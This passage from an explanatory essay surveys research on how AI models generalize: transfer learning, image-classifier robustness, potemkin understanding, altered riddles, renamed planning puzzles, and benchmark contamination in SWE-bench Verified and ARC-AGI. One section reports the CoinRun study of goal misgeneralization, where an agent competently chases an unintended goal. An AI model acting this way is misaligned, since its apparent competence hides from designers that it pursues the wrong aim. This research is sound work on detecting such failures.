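These models differed in many ways besides their training in mathematics, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, using two methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate worked solutions word by word. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own solutions, and training makes it more likely to produce solutions like those that reach the right answer. The copies trained with reinforcement learning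 generally improved in other subjects too, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning often lost some general abilities, and their internal representations changed much more.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model can already do, while imitation also pushes it towards the wording and habits of whoever wrote the solutions, including habits unrelated to mathematics. The experiment therefore changed both the training method and the author of the solutions. A third group of copies that imitated their own correct solutions would help separate the effects of these two changes. The result is still a reason not to assume that all mathematics training has the same effect.

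### Facts a model can repeat but not use

A language model can learn a fact in one form and fail to use it in another. If it learns from its training text that Ana's teacher was Boris, it may be unable to say whom Boris taught. Researchers call this the *reversal curse*. The same model can usually answer correctly if the sentence about Ana is in its prompt.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Learning*, see this as part of a wider problem. A model learns what helps with its training task, but it may not learn other things that the same text implies and that would be useful later. Rats can learn things before they are useful, at least in mazes. After wandering through a maze without any reward, they find their way quickly once there is food in it.

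In one experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained models on made-up codebooks. The models learned to recite the definitions in every codebook, but practised encoding messages with only some of them. They failed to encode messages with the others unless the definitions were in the prompt.

This looks like evidence against the view that intelligence is mostly knowledge, because the model can state the relevant facts but doesn't use them. The codebooks make it harder to defend that view by arguing that the model learned a string of words and not the fact, since the same words were enough when they appeared in the prompt.

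Lampinen and colleagues suggest giving models something like *episodic memory*, a store of past experiences that they can retrieve and reread. This helped with many of the tasks in their experiments, but they used an ideal retrieval system that always supplied a relevant experience. Its role was similar to that of the hint in Gick and Holyoak's experiment, which told students that a story they had read would be useful. A real system would have to find the right memory itself, which most of the students failed to do without the hint.

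Another approach is to work out a text's implications before training on it. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues had a model draw inferences from a text in its prompt and added these inferences to the training data. This made the facts more usable after training, but researchers can be sure of including the implications that will matter only if they can guess them in advance.

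### New rules in simple worlds

Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, controlled exactly how new each test was. Their worlds are Sudoku-like puzzles on a six-by-six grid. Every row and column must contain each number from 1 to 6 once, and each world adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. One rule might require the six numbers on a diagonal to be all different, and another might require each number in the last row to be three more than the number above it in the first row, starting again at 1 after 6.

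They trained small networks of just over a million parameters on 500 such worlds. Some networks received a symbolic description of the extra rules, some two solved puzzles from the same world, and some no information about the rules. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each group solved completely.

| What was new in the test | No information | Description | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
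| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| Two rules that never occurred together in training | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule whose parts had occurred together | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule whose parts had never all occurred together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

In one example from the table's last row, the networks had learned rules that linked two rows by a fixed difference, but had never been trained on one that linked two columns. When such a rule appeared in the test, the networks did much worse with a correct description of it than with none.

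Gangloff and Hůla think the network relied too heavily on the description. Every training puzzle included a correct one, so the network never had to work out the rules from the numbers already in the grid. When the description was unfamiliar, it had no other way to find the rules. To test this, they trained another network with the description missing from half of its examples. It scored 58.8% on the unfamiliar rules, compared with 34.6% for the original network, and only one or two points lower on familiar ones.

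Relevant training data also helped. When Gangloff and Hůla added worlds with other rules that linked columns, the network with descriptions went from 17.5 points below the uninformed network to 22 points above it. This is a mixed result for the knowledge view, because stating the missing fact made the failure worse, while showing the network more cases in which the parts of the rule occurred together repaired it.

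The ranking of descriptions and examples on familiar rules is less certain because it reversed when training was shorter. The experiments also included only one type of small network and no language models.

### When earlier learning gets in the way

Cosmologists use neural networks to estimate properties of the universe from how matter clumps together. Training them takes many simulations that require a lot of computing, especially for theories beyond the standard model of cosmology. In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 22,000 simulations of the standard model, then fine-tuned it on far fewer simulations that included new physics.

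Earlier training often helped. When the new simulations included *neutrinos* (very light particles) with mass, the network needed almost ten times fewer of these simulations to reach a given overall error. Earlier training also reduced the overall error when the new simulations used a modified law of gravity. It made almost no difference in one case where the new simulations held all the standard properties fixed, because what the network had learned about those properties was not useful there.

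But some estimates got worse. Neutrinos with mass smooth out small clumps of matter, and so does a lower value of σ₈, a standard measure of how clumpy the universe is. Neutrinos had no mass in the standard simulations, so the network had learned to attribute all such smoothing to σ₈. As a simplified example, suppose clumpiness is σ₈'s contribution minus the neutrinos' contribution. If neutrinos have no mass, a reading of 8 always means that σ₈ contributes 8. Once they have mass, it could also mean 10 − 2, in which case the network's rule would give 8 for σ₈'s contribution instead of 10.

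This negative transfer appeared when the network used a summary of the data that was particularly sensitive to neutrino mass. When it was fine-tuned on few new simulations, its estimates of both σ₈ and the neutrino mass were worse than those of a network with no earlier training. Krishnaraj and colleagues examined which parts of the data the network relied on and found that fine-tuning had reversed how it used small clumps to estimate σ₈, so it first had to unlearn what it had learned from the standard simulations.

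The network's design also mattered. The best version had spare outputs during its first training that could later be used for the new properties. The worst version kept its earlier layers fixed, so they couldn't unlearn anything, and trained only a new final part. This made even the overall error worse than starting from scratch. This kind of error is awkward for a scientist looking for new physics, because the network tends to attribute an unfamiliar effect to a familiar cause.

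### How far small models speak for large ones

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those now in everyday use. They can show that a certain gap in the training data is enough to cause a certain failure, but the size of the failure in a small network is weak evidence of how often a large one will fail. Large language models are also trained on text about many things that are missing from a small model's data. That text certainly includes Newton's law, for instance, which the orbit network had to infer from its data.

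Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of whether this is enough. They gave three leading language models of 2025 a planet's position at 450 points and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked the models to predict the force at the rest. The predictions were mostly poor. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers were forces, so the models were like Gick and Holyoak's students who got no hint. Telling the models that the numbers were forces would have shown whether they failed to recognise the law or to apply it. Newer models may well do better at both.

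Making a model larger doesn't necessarily remove the cause of a failure. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with waves, longer lists of numbers for each bin soon stopped improving the network's map of positions, while fewer bins improved it dramatically. A larger model trained only on the same pictures of cows and camels would still learn the shortcut, but one with broader training might have seen camels on grass. The best guide to whether a failure found in a small experiment will carry over to a larger model is therefore whether the larger model's data fill the gap that caused it, which outsiders usually can't check for the largest language models.

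### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent can also fail by keeping its skill in a new setting but using it for the wrong purpose, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and pits to reach a coin.

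Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a game in which it was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, and the agent became good at the game. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

In training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned exactly the same reward, so nothing in the agent's experience favoured the goal its designers intended. The stars and moons example had the same ambiguity, but in a label rather than a goal. The agent looked competent as it headed to the wrong destination, so its failure was harder to notice than if it had lost its skill and fallen into the first pit.

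Placing the coin randomly in just a few percent of the training levels made the failure much less common. In the example with cows and camels, the fraction would have to be more than a ninth, because shape was sometimes wrong. Going for the coin always earns the reward, so every level with the coin somewhere else favours going for the coin. However, a designer has to think of moving the coin.

In another of their games, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so picking one up was always useful. When keys were plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use.

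Neither experiment shows what an agent's aim is. An agent that runs past the coin is not aiming for it, but it could be aiming to move right, to reach the wall at the end, or to repeat whatever movements usually came before a reward. To tell these aims apart, researchers have to build more levels in which each aim would lead the agent to a different place.

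## Tests that change the question and keep the model fixed

Anyone who can use a model can change the questions to investigate which cues it relies on, while few people can retrain a large model to find out. A tester might replace a photograph of a banana with a sketch, or give the moves in a puzzle new names. The model stays the same, so a change in its score too large to be luck must come from the questions. It is harder to tell whether the model had relied on something that shouldn't matter or the new questions are more difficult.

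### Building the same test twice

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, such as payphones and rocking chairs. For about a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures of a similar age from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the originals. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and picked those that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it is its *selection frequency*. The researchers then chose 10,000 pictures with selection frequencies similar to those of the originals.

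Every model did worse on the new pictures, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Luck can't explain this, because with 10,000 pictures it rarely moves a score by more than a point. A more worrying possibility was that developers had spent years adjusting their models to the old test pictures. The newest models would then have lost the most, but they lost slightly less. In per cent, the accuracies lay close to a straight line:

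new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model with 60% on the old test would lose 13.6 points on the new one, and a model with 80% would lose 11.4.

The remaining explanation was some systematic difference between the two sets of pictures. To see how much the choice of pictures mattered, Recht and colleagues made two more tests from the same pool, using pictures that more of the workers had picked.

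| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked them | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often picked in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues had checked the labels by hand in all three test sets, so the 14-point difference in accuracy came from a detail of how the images were selected. The difference was about as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks (then the standard design for images) in the study, excluding the old AlexNet and a few models built to match it.

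The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 71%, so by this measure the matched pictures in the table should have been no harder, yet accuracy on them was 11.7 points lower. One likely cause is measurement error. An unclear picture that half of all people would pick still has about a one in eighteen chance of getting at least eight votes out of ten, so a pool with many unclear pictures will supply many whose measured frequency is too high. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the frequencies again, corrected for this error and estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

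So the new test was probably harder than its makers intended. That doesn't fully explain the models' lower scores, because people seem to do about equally well on the old and new tests. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment that found this for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues found much the same in a small check on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures whose test set they had also rebuilt.

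### Where the line comes from

Recht and colleagues suggest a simple way such a line could arise, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Suppose every picture has a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s. The chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the function that gives the area under a bell curve, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

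Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Take an old test with an average difficulty of 0 and a new one with an average of 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier with skill 1 gets 76% on the old test and 64% on the new one. With skill 1.5 it gets 86% and 76%. The better classifier loses less and the order stays the same, as in the real results. (Strictly, the relation is straight only after applying the inverse of Φ to both accuracies, and Recht and colleagues found that this also fits their data better.)

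This explanation doesn't rely on shortcuts or cheating, but it assumes that all classifiers find the same pictures difficult. A classifier far above the line would contradict that assumption.

### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests but loses far more. Taori and colleagues wanted a measure of robustness that would not just reward models for being accurate in the first place. They fitted a line to ordinary models and defined

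effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy the line predicts

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million web pictures and their captions. CLIP learned to tell which caption belongs to which picture, so it can classify a photograph by choosing the category name that matches it best, without any ImageNet training examples. This is called *zero-shot* classification. The predictions below use Recht and colleagues' line.

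| Model | Old test | New test | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, an ordinary ImageNet model | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | +0.3 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 64.4 | +5.7 |
| CLIP, with a final classifier fitted to ImageNet | 85.4 | 75.9 | 74.6 | +1.3 |

For zero-shot CLIP, the prediction is 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4, and the model scored 70.1. The prediction is approximate because Taori and colleagues fit their line after stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. The stretching matters most for very accurate models, such as EfficientNet-L2, which gets 88.3% on the old test. The straight line gives it an effective robustness of +2.4, while Taori and colleagues report +1.1.

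A model's effective robustness can also rise while its accuracy falls. Taori and colleagues studied networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to a picture. On a test of whether answers stay right across neighbouring video frames, these networks averaged 6.7 points above the line but were 8.5 points less accurate than the same kind of network with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison *relative robustness*, and they want a useful technique to improve both relative and effective robustness.

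Across 204 image models, few techniques improved robustness to natural changes, such as new photographs or unusual camera angles. Methods that helped with artificial changes, such as blur or noise, mostly did nothing for natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of pictures, but that didn't always work. One network trained on 300 million pictures did slightly worse on natural changes than expected from its accuracy on the standard test.

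### Why CLIP did better

Across seven natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%. Fitting a final classifier to ImageNet raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, which Radford and colleagues compare to about three years of progress in the field. But average accuracy under the shifts fell slightly, including drops of 4.7 points on artistic renderings and 3.8 on objects photographed at odd angles. The extra ImageNet accuracy may have come from cues that hold only in ImageNet, though they say they have no confident answer.

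CLIP's training differed from that of earlier models in several ways, so it was unclear which difference explained its success. Its use of language was an obvious candidate. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one network on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. Both stayed close to the line for ImageNet models, so the language had added little or no robustness.

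Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, training a classifier without any language model on about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures and using the captions only to search for category names. The classifier could match CLIP-style training on the same collection. The number of pictures wasn't the cause either, because earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a collection moves a model down the line but not off it. They concluded that the variety of the pictures was the main cause, and that language had helped indirectly, because captions make it practical to collect varied pictures without paying anyone to label them.

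Later work mostly supports this. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models trained on several different web collections were robust, while those trained by the same method on the captioned ImageNet pictures were not. But Fang and colleagues' caption-trained network reached only about 31% on ImageNet, far below CLIP's 76%, so the explanation may not hold for stronger models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the question open. Variety is also hard to measure in advance, so developers can't use the finding to predict how much robustness a particular collection will provide.

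CLIP may seem robust only because fewer of the test images are new to it. Radford and colleagues think its training data probably includes many drawings and paintings, in which case a sketch of a banana is a new kind of picture for an ImageNet model but not for CLIP. Handwritten digits are a better test, because Radford and colleagues found almost no pictures like them in the training data. CLIP read only 88% of the MNIST digits correctly, worse than one of the simplest statistical methods applied directly to the pixels. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does "little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization". *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that CLIP was generally no more robust than comparable standard models, except on natural shifts.

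This is roughly what the knowledge view of intelligence predicts. Broader training made performance fall less steeply, but it still fell where the training provided little relevant knowledge.

### Recognising things by their shape

Most of these tests change many things about a picture at once. A study led by Biyu J. He of New York University, published in *iScience* in September 2026, varied three of them separately. According to the news report *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026), the research team altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture of objects such as cats, cars and corn on the cob, then showed the results to people and to more than 200 neural networks. When only the overall shape could identify the object, the networks did worse than people, whatever their design.

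Voss gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the gap is unclear. The report describes the problem as structural rather than a lack of data, but the evidence doesn't establish that. According to the report, the team thinks networks learn to rely on texture because texture and label usually go together in standard training pictures, as in other cases of shortcut learning. If that is right, training on different pictures might well fix the problem, and Voss lists synthetic training pictures among the remedies.

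### Defining a concept and using it

Testers can change the task they give a language model as well as the material. A person who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one, and exams rely on this. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that it may be unsafe to assume the same of a language model.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, with one correct interpretation f\*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any person who agrees with f\* on all of them agrees with it everywhere. A language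 model might have misunderstandings that no person has, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the false villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to use it in three ways: say whether an example was a case of it, write an example, and edit an example so that it became (or stopped being) a case.

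| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classifying so that 1 would mean guessing, since random yes-or-no answers are wrong half the time. Classifying therefore has the highest reported rate, even though the models made the fewest mistakes on it.

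In one case, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and said so when asked. To see how common such contradictions were, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write examples and non-examples of a concept and later judge their own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases. o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, did so in under 2%.

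In a further test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time overall, and 33% for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower limit on potemkin understanding, since a model may also fail to notice its mistakes. But a model that understands what a second cousin is could still give a wrong grade because it made a mistake in working out a family tree.

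The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with people, because no people took these tests. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make such mistakes. That is easy to believe for rhymes but less obvious for game theory, where plenty of students can recite the definition of an equilibrium and then fail to find one. A definition may be a poor keystone. To allow for this, Mancoridis and colleagues simulated harder keystones that also required correct classifications, and found that passing them improved the odds of later success only modestly.

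### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested people in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that it no longer needed a clever answer. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that one night has passed. In another original, a horse on a five-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away, because the rope isn't tied to anything. In the altered version, the food is three metres away, within reach of the rope.

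Nine language models answered each of the 60 questions ten times. At Princeton University, 100 adults each answered three real riddles and three altered ones. Fascendini and colleagues checked which riddles the models had memorised by giving them the first 40% of each real riddle and asking them to continue it word for word.

| | Real riddles, % right | Altered riddles, % right | Riddles recited almost exactly, % |
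|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| All models | 84.9 | 50.7 | |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | |

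The models did much better on the real riddles, and people did much better on the altered ones. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from treating the question as a trick. People's errors on real riddles were more mixed, with 57.6% coming from taking the question literally.

Models that could recite more of the riddles also solved more of them. For a given riddle, each one-standard-deviation increase in a model's recall of the text multiplied its odds of solving the original by 1.43 and its odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. From a 50% chance, that is a rise to about 59% on the original and a fall to about 43% on the altered version. General ability can't easily explain both effects, since it should help with both versions.

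A model that has memorised a riddle can still answer an altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same number of riddles, but Claude got about a third of the altered versions right and Gemini got 86%. Gemini looked for a trick in about 98% of the real riddles and only 3% of the altered ones, a larger difference than people showed. The weakness in the other eight models is therefore not common to all language models.

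The comparison also favoured the people in several ways. All the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, while the people had as long as they liked. Each person also saw real and altered riddles mixed together, and might have noticed that some were plain questions, whereas a model saw every question on its own. Hardly any of the people had met the riddles before (Fascendini and colleagues excluded only eight of 600 answers for familiarity), so the experiment compared models that knew many of the riddles with people who didn't. Someone who had often heard the cowboy riddle might well answer "the horse" to the altered version, much as the chess experts in Kilov's account reused a familiar method when a better one was available. A group of riddle enthusiasts would have made a useful comparison.

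Some altered riddles also have two defensible answers. For example, the cowboy's horse may still be called Sunday even if he leaves on a Monday. Fascendini and colleagues discovered this while marking, and in the figures above they counted such answers as correct when they made sense. A stricter marking scheme gave the same overall pattern.

A more basic objection is that looking for a trick is reasonable. People seldom ask how three girls with three umbrellas could stay dry unless there is a catch. Fascendini and colleagues accept that guessing there is a trick may be statistically rational, but reply that the models still haven't checked whether the question needs one. They are right about the practical danger, because a user whose problem resembles a famous one needs an answer to the problem as written.

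### Changed sums and renamed blocks

Unlike the altered riddles, some tests change a problem without changing the method needed to solve it. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned school arithmetic problems into templates in which they could change the names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small, lowered accuracy by up to 65%, because models tended to use the extra number. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models would do on the same problems.

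Planning puzzles can be disguised more thoroughly. In BlocksWorld, the player has to rearrange stacks of blocks using four moves: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Mystery BlocksWorld has the same rules, but every term has an unrelated name. "Pick up" might become "attack", and a block that is on top of another might "crave" it. The prompt gives all the rules, so only the usual meanings of the words are missing. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 300 puzzles in both forms.

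| Model | Usual names, % solved | New names, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 40 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning model) | 66 | 10 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 96 | 35 |

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. One such model, QwQ-32B, wrote about 16,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) on each renamed puzzle, more than four times as many as on the ordinary version, but its success rate still fell by nearly two thirds.

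Kharlapenko and colleagues then examined QwQ's internal representations during those 16,000 tokens. They made up 14 more sets of names and compared the model's representations of words that stood for the same move. (A language model's representation of a word depends on the text before it.) The representations grew more alike over about the first 7,000 tokens, and then their similarity levelled off. Partway through a solution, for example, the representation of "attack" had moved towards those of the words that meant "pick up" in the other puzzles.

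To test whether these similar representations affect the answer, Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged each move's representations from late in successful solutions and mixed the averages into the early stages of new solutions. This improved accuracy by up to about ten points with some sets of names, but by much less on average. Removing the adapted representations reduced accuracy by 2.9 points more than removing mismatched ones. These effects are real but small, and the adaptation probably explains only part of QwQ's success.

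Even random numbers helped when Kharlapenko and colleagues mixed them into the model's early layers, presumably because they blurred the words' ordinary meanings. The results for different names also suggest that these meanings were getting in the way. QwQ solved between 5% and 47% of the puzzles depending on the names, and did worst when the names formed a coherent story of their own, such as planting and harvesting. This is a kind of negative transfer, in which knowing what a word usually means makes it harder to use the word in a new way.

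Reasoning training doesn't seem to have created the ability to adapt. When the model from which QwQ was made read QwQ's solutions, its representations changed in much the same way, but a little more slowly. The original model lacked the habit of writing thousands of tokens of useful working. If that is generally true, then switching off extended reasoning, as in the riddle experiment, removes the text in which a model could adapt to an altered question. The riddle results would then describe how models answer without extended reasoning, and might be quite different with it. But Kharlapenko and colleagues studied only one reasoning model closely, on one kind of puzzle, and even there the adaptation often wasn't enough.

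### When the answers are in the training data

One set of names in the planning experiment consisted of random strings of letters. QwQ recognised the puzzle as BlocksWorld, translated the strings back into the usual moves and finished in about 2,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that its training data included some version of the disguised puzzle, and left this set out of their analysis. Such contamination can make a reasoning test measure memory instead. Public tests are particularly vulnerable because people discuss them online and developers then train the next model on those discussions.

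A developer with access to the training data can search it for the test questions. Radford and colleagues did this for CLIP with 35 collections of test pictures. Typically about 2% of a collection also appeared in the training data, and this rarely changed the overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The largest overlap was 21.5%, in a test of recognising the country where a photograph was taken, but it raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. The training captions for those pictures often didn't mention the place, so CLIP had often seen the pictures without the answers. The search program could have missed some copies among the 400 million training pictures.

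Outsiders usually have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on the test material, as Fascendini and colleagues did with half-finished riddles. A model that continues a text word for word was almost certainly trained on it. Failing to do so doesn't rule out training on it, because the model may have memorised the answer but not the wording of the question. Another precaution is to use material newer than the model. Mancoridis and colleagues' test of literary concepts included poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended.

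SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the program's code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. The problems and their original solutions are public. For a time it was the best-known measure of how well AI models write software, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced that it no longer considered the benchmark useful for this purpose. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that an audit had found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

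The audit found a second fault that makes the first one worse. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and in at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark), the automatic tests rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might accept only solutions that use a function name the problem never mentions. A good programmer who hasn't seen the original solution will probably fail such a test, while a model that remembers it will pass. A higher score on these problems is therefore a sign of memorization, and the closer models get to 100%, the more the remaining differences between them may depend on memorization.

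Altering the questions removes the benefit of memorised answers, but it may lower the score too far if the model repeats those answers where they are now wrong. Suppose a model can solve 60% of some type of problem and has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. If it repeats the memorised answers and solves 60% of the rest, it scores 72%. If it repeats them on an altered version where they are all wrong, it scores 42%. The original test overstates its ability on new problems by 12 points, and the altered test understates it by 18. The 30-point difference equals the share of the test it had memorised, but a user could not infer from either score alone that the model solves 60% of problems unlike those it memorised.

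## Tests built from tasks no system has seen

When testers change a known question, they can't be sure how much of the original the model remembers. A new kind of task avoids this problem, at least until developers start training on it. The best-known such tests are the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet began in 2019. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so he wanted tasks that a system would have to learn on the spot, with little help from stored knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that he and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now develops the tests and runs AI models on them.

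### Working out a rule from two examples

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. People see colours, but a language model usually receives each colour as a digit. In this made-up puzzle, 0 is black, 2 is red and 3 is green:

```
before         after
3 3 3 3 0      3 3 3 3 0
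3 0 0 3 0      3 2 2 3 0
3 0 0 3 0      3 2 2 3 0
3 3 3 3 0      3 3 3 3 0
0 0 0 0 2      0 0 0 0 0
```

In another pair, the outline is blue (1), the stray square is yellow (4), and the inside of the outline turns yellow. The new grid has a grey outline (5) and an orange stray square (7).

The solver first has to see the twelve 3s as one object with an inside. Comparing the grids then shows that the inside fills with colour and the stray square disappears. The red filling could mean "always use red", "use the stray square's colour" or, to a solver that reads digits, "use the number one lower than the outline's". The example with yellow inside a blue outline fits only the second rule, so the inside of the grey outline should turn orange, the colour of its stray square.

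A puzzle like this requires notions such as object, inside and outside, but no facts about the world. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising one answer doesn't help with the next. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds over a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and about five minutes over one from ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and its puzzles often combine several rules.

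The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answer straight away did badly for years, however much text they trained on, and the models that finally did well reason at length before answering. This seems to support the view that intelligence lies in applying knowledge. But *ARC-AGI-3* also argues that these models reason well only in subjects they know a lot about and where a program can check their answers during training. It adds that human reasoning has no such limit, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments on bridge players and accountants whose rules had changed.

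### From 3% to over 90% in fourteen months

ARC-AGI-2 was very hard for AI at first. A panel of people averaged 60% at $17 per task, eWeek reported, while OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% at $200 per task. The best score in May 2025 was 3.0%, by OpenAI's o3. In June, ARC Prize wrote of "common and complete failure" and said it was now very confident that general AI still needed new ideas.

By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. ARC Prize also verified a system by the company Poetiq. The system used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers and scored 54% at $30 per task. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%.

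Some of this progress may have come from practice on the same type of puzzle. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, have it solve them, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. With enough practice puzzles, a hidden test puzzle will probably resemble one the model has already solved, even if none of the test puzzles leaked. The team that won the 2025 competition trained a small model on artificial puzzles and scored 24% at $0.20 per task.

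ARC Prize believes something similar has happened with the leading commercial models, whether or not their developers meant it to. It cites a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. The prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those digits. ARC-AGI puzzles were almost certainly in the model's training data. The line is weaker evidence that this exposure raised the model's score, because the public puzzles and discussions of them are widely available online, and a model could learn the colours without much practice at solving the puzzles.

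### Games without instructions

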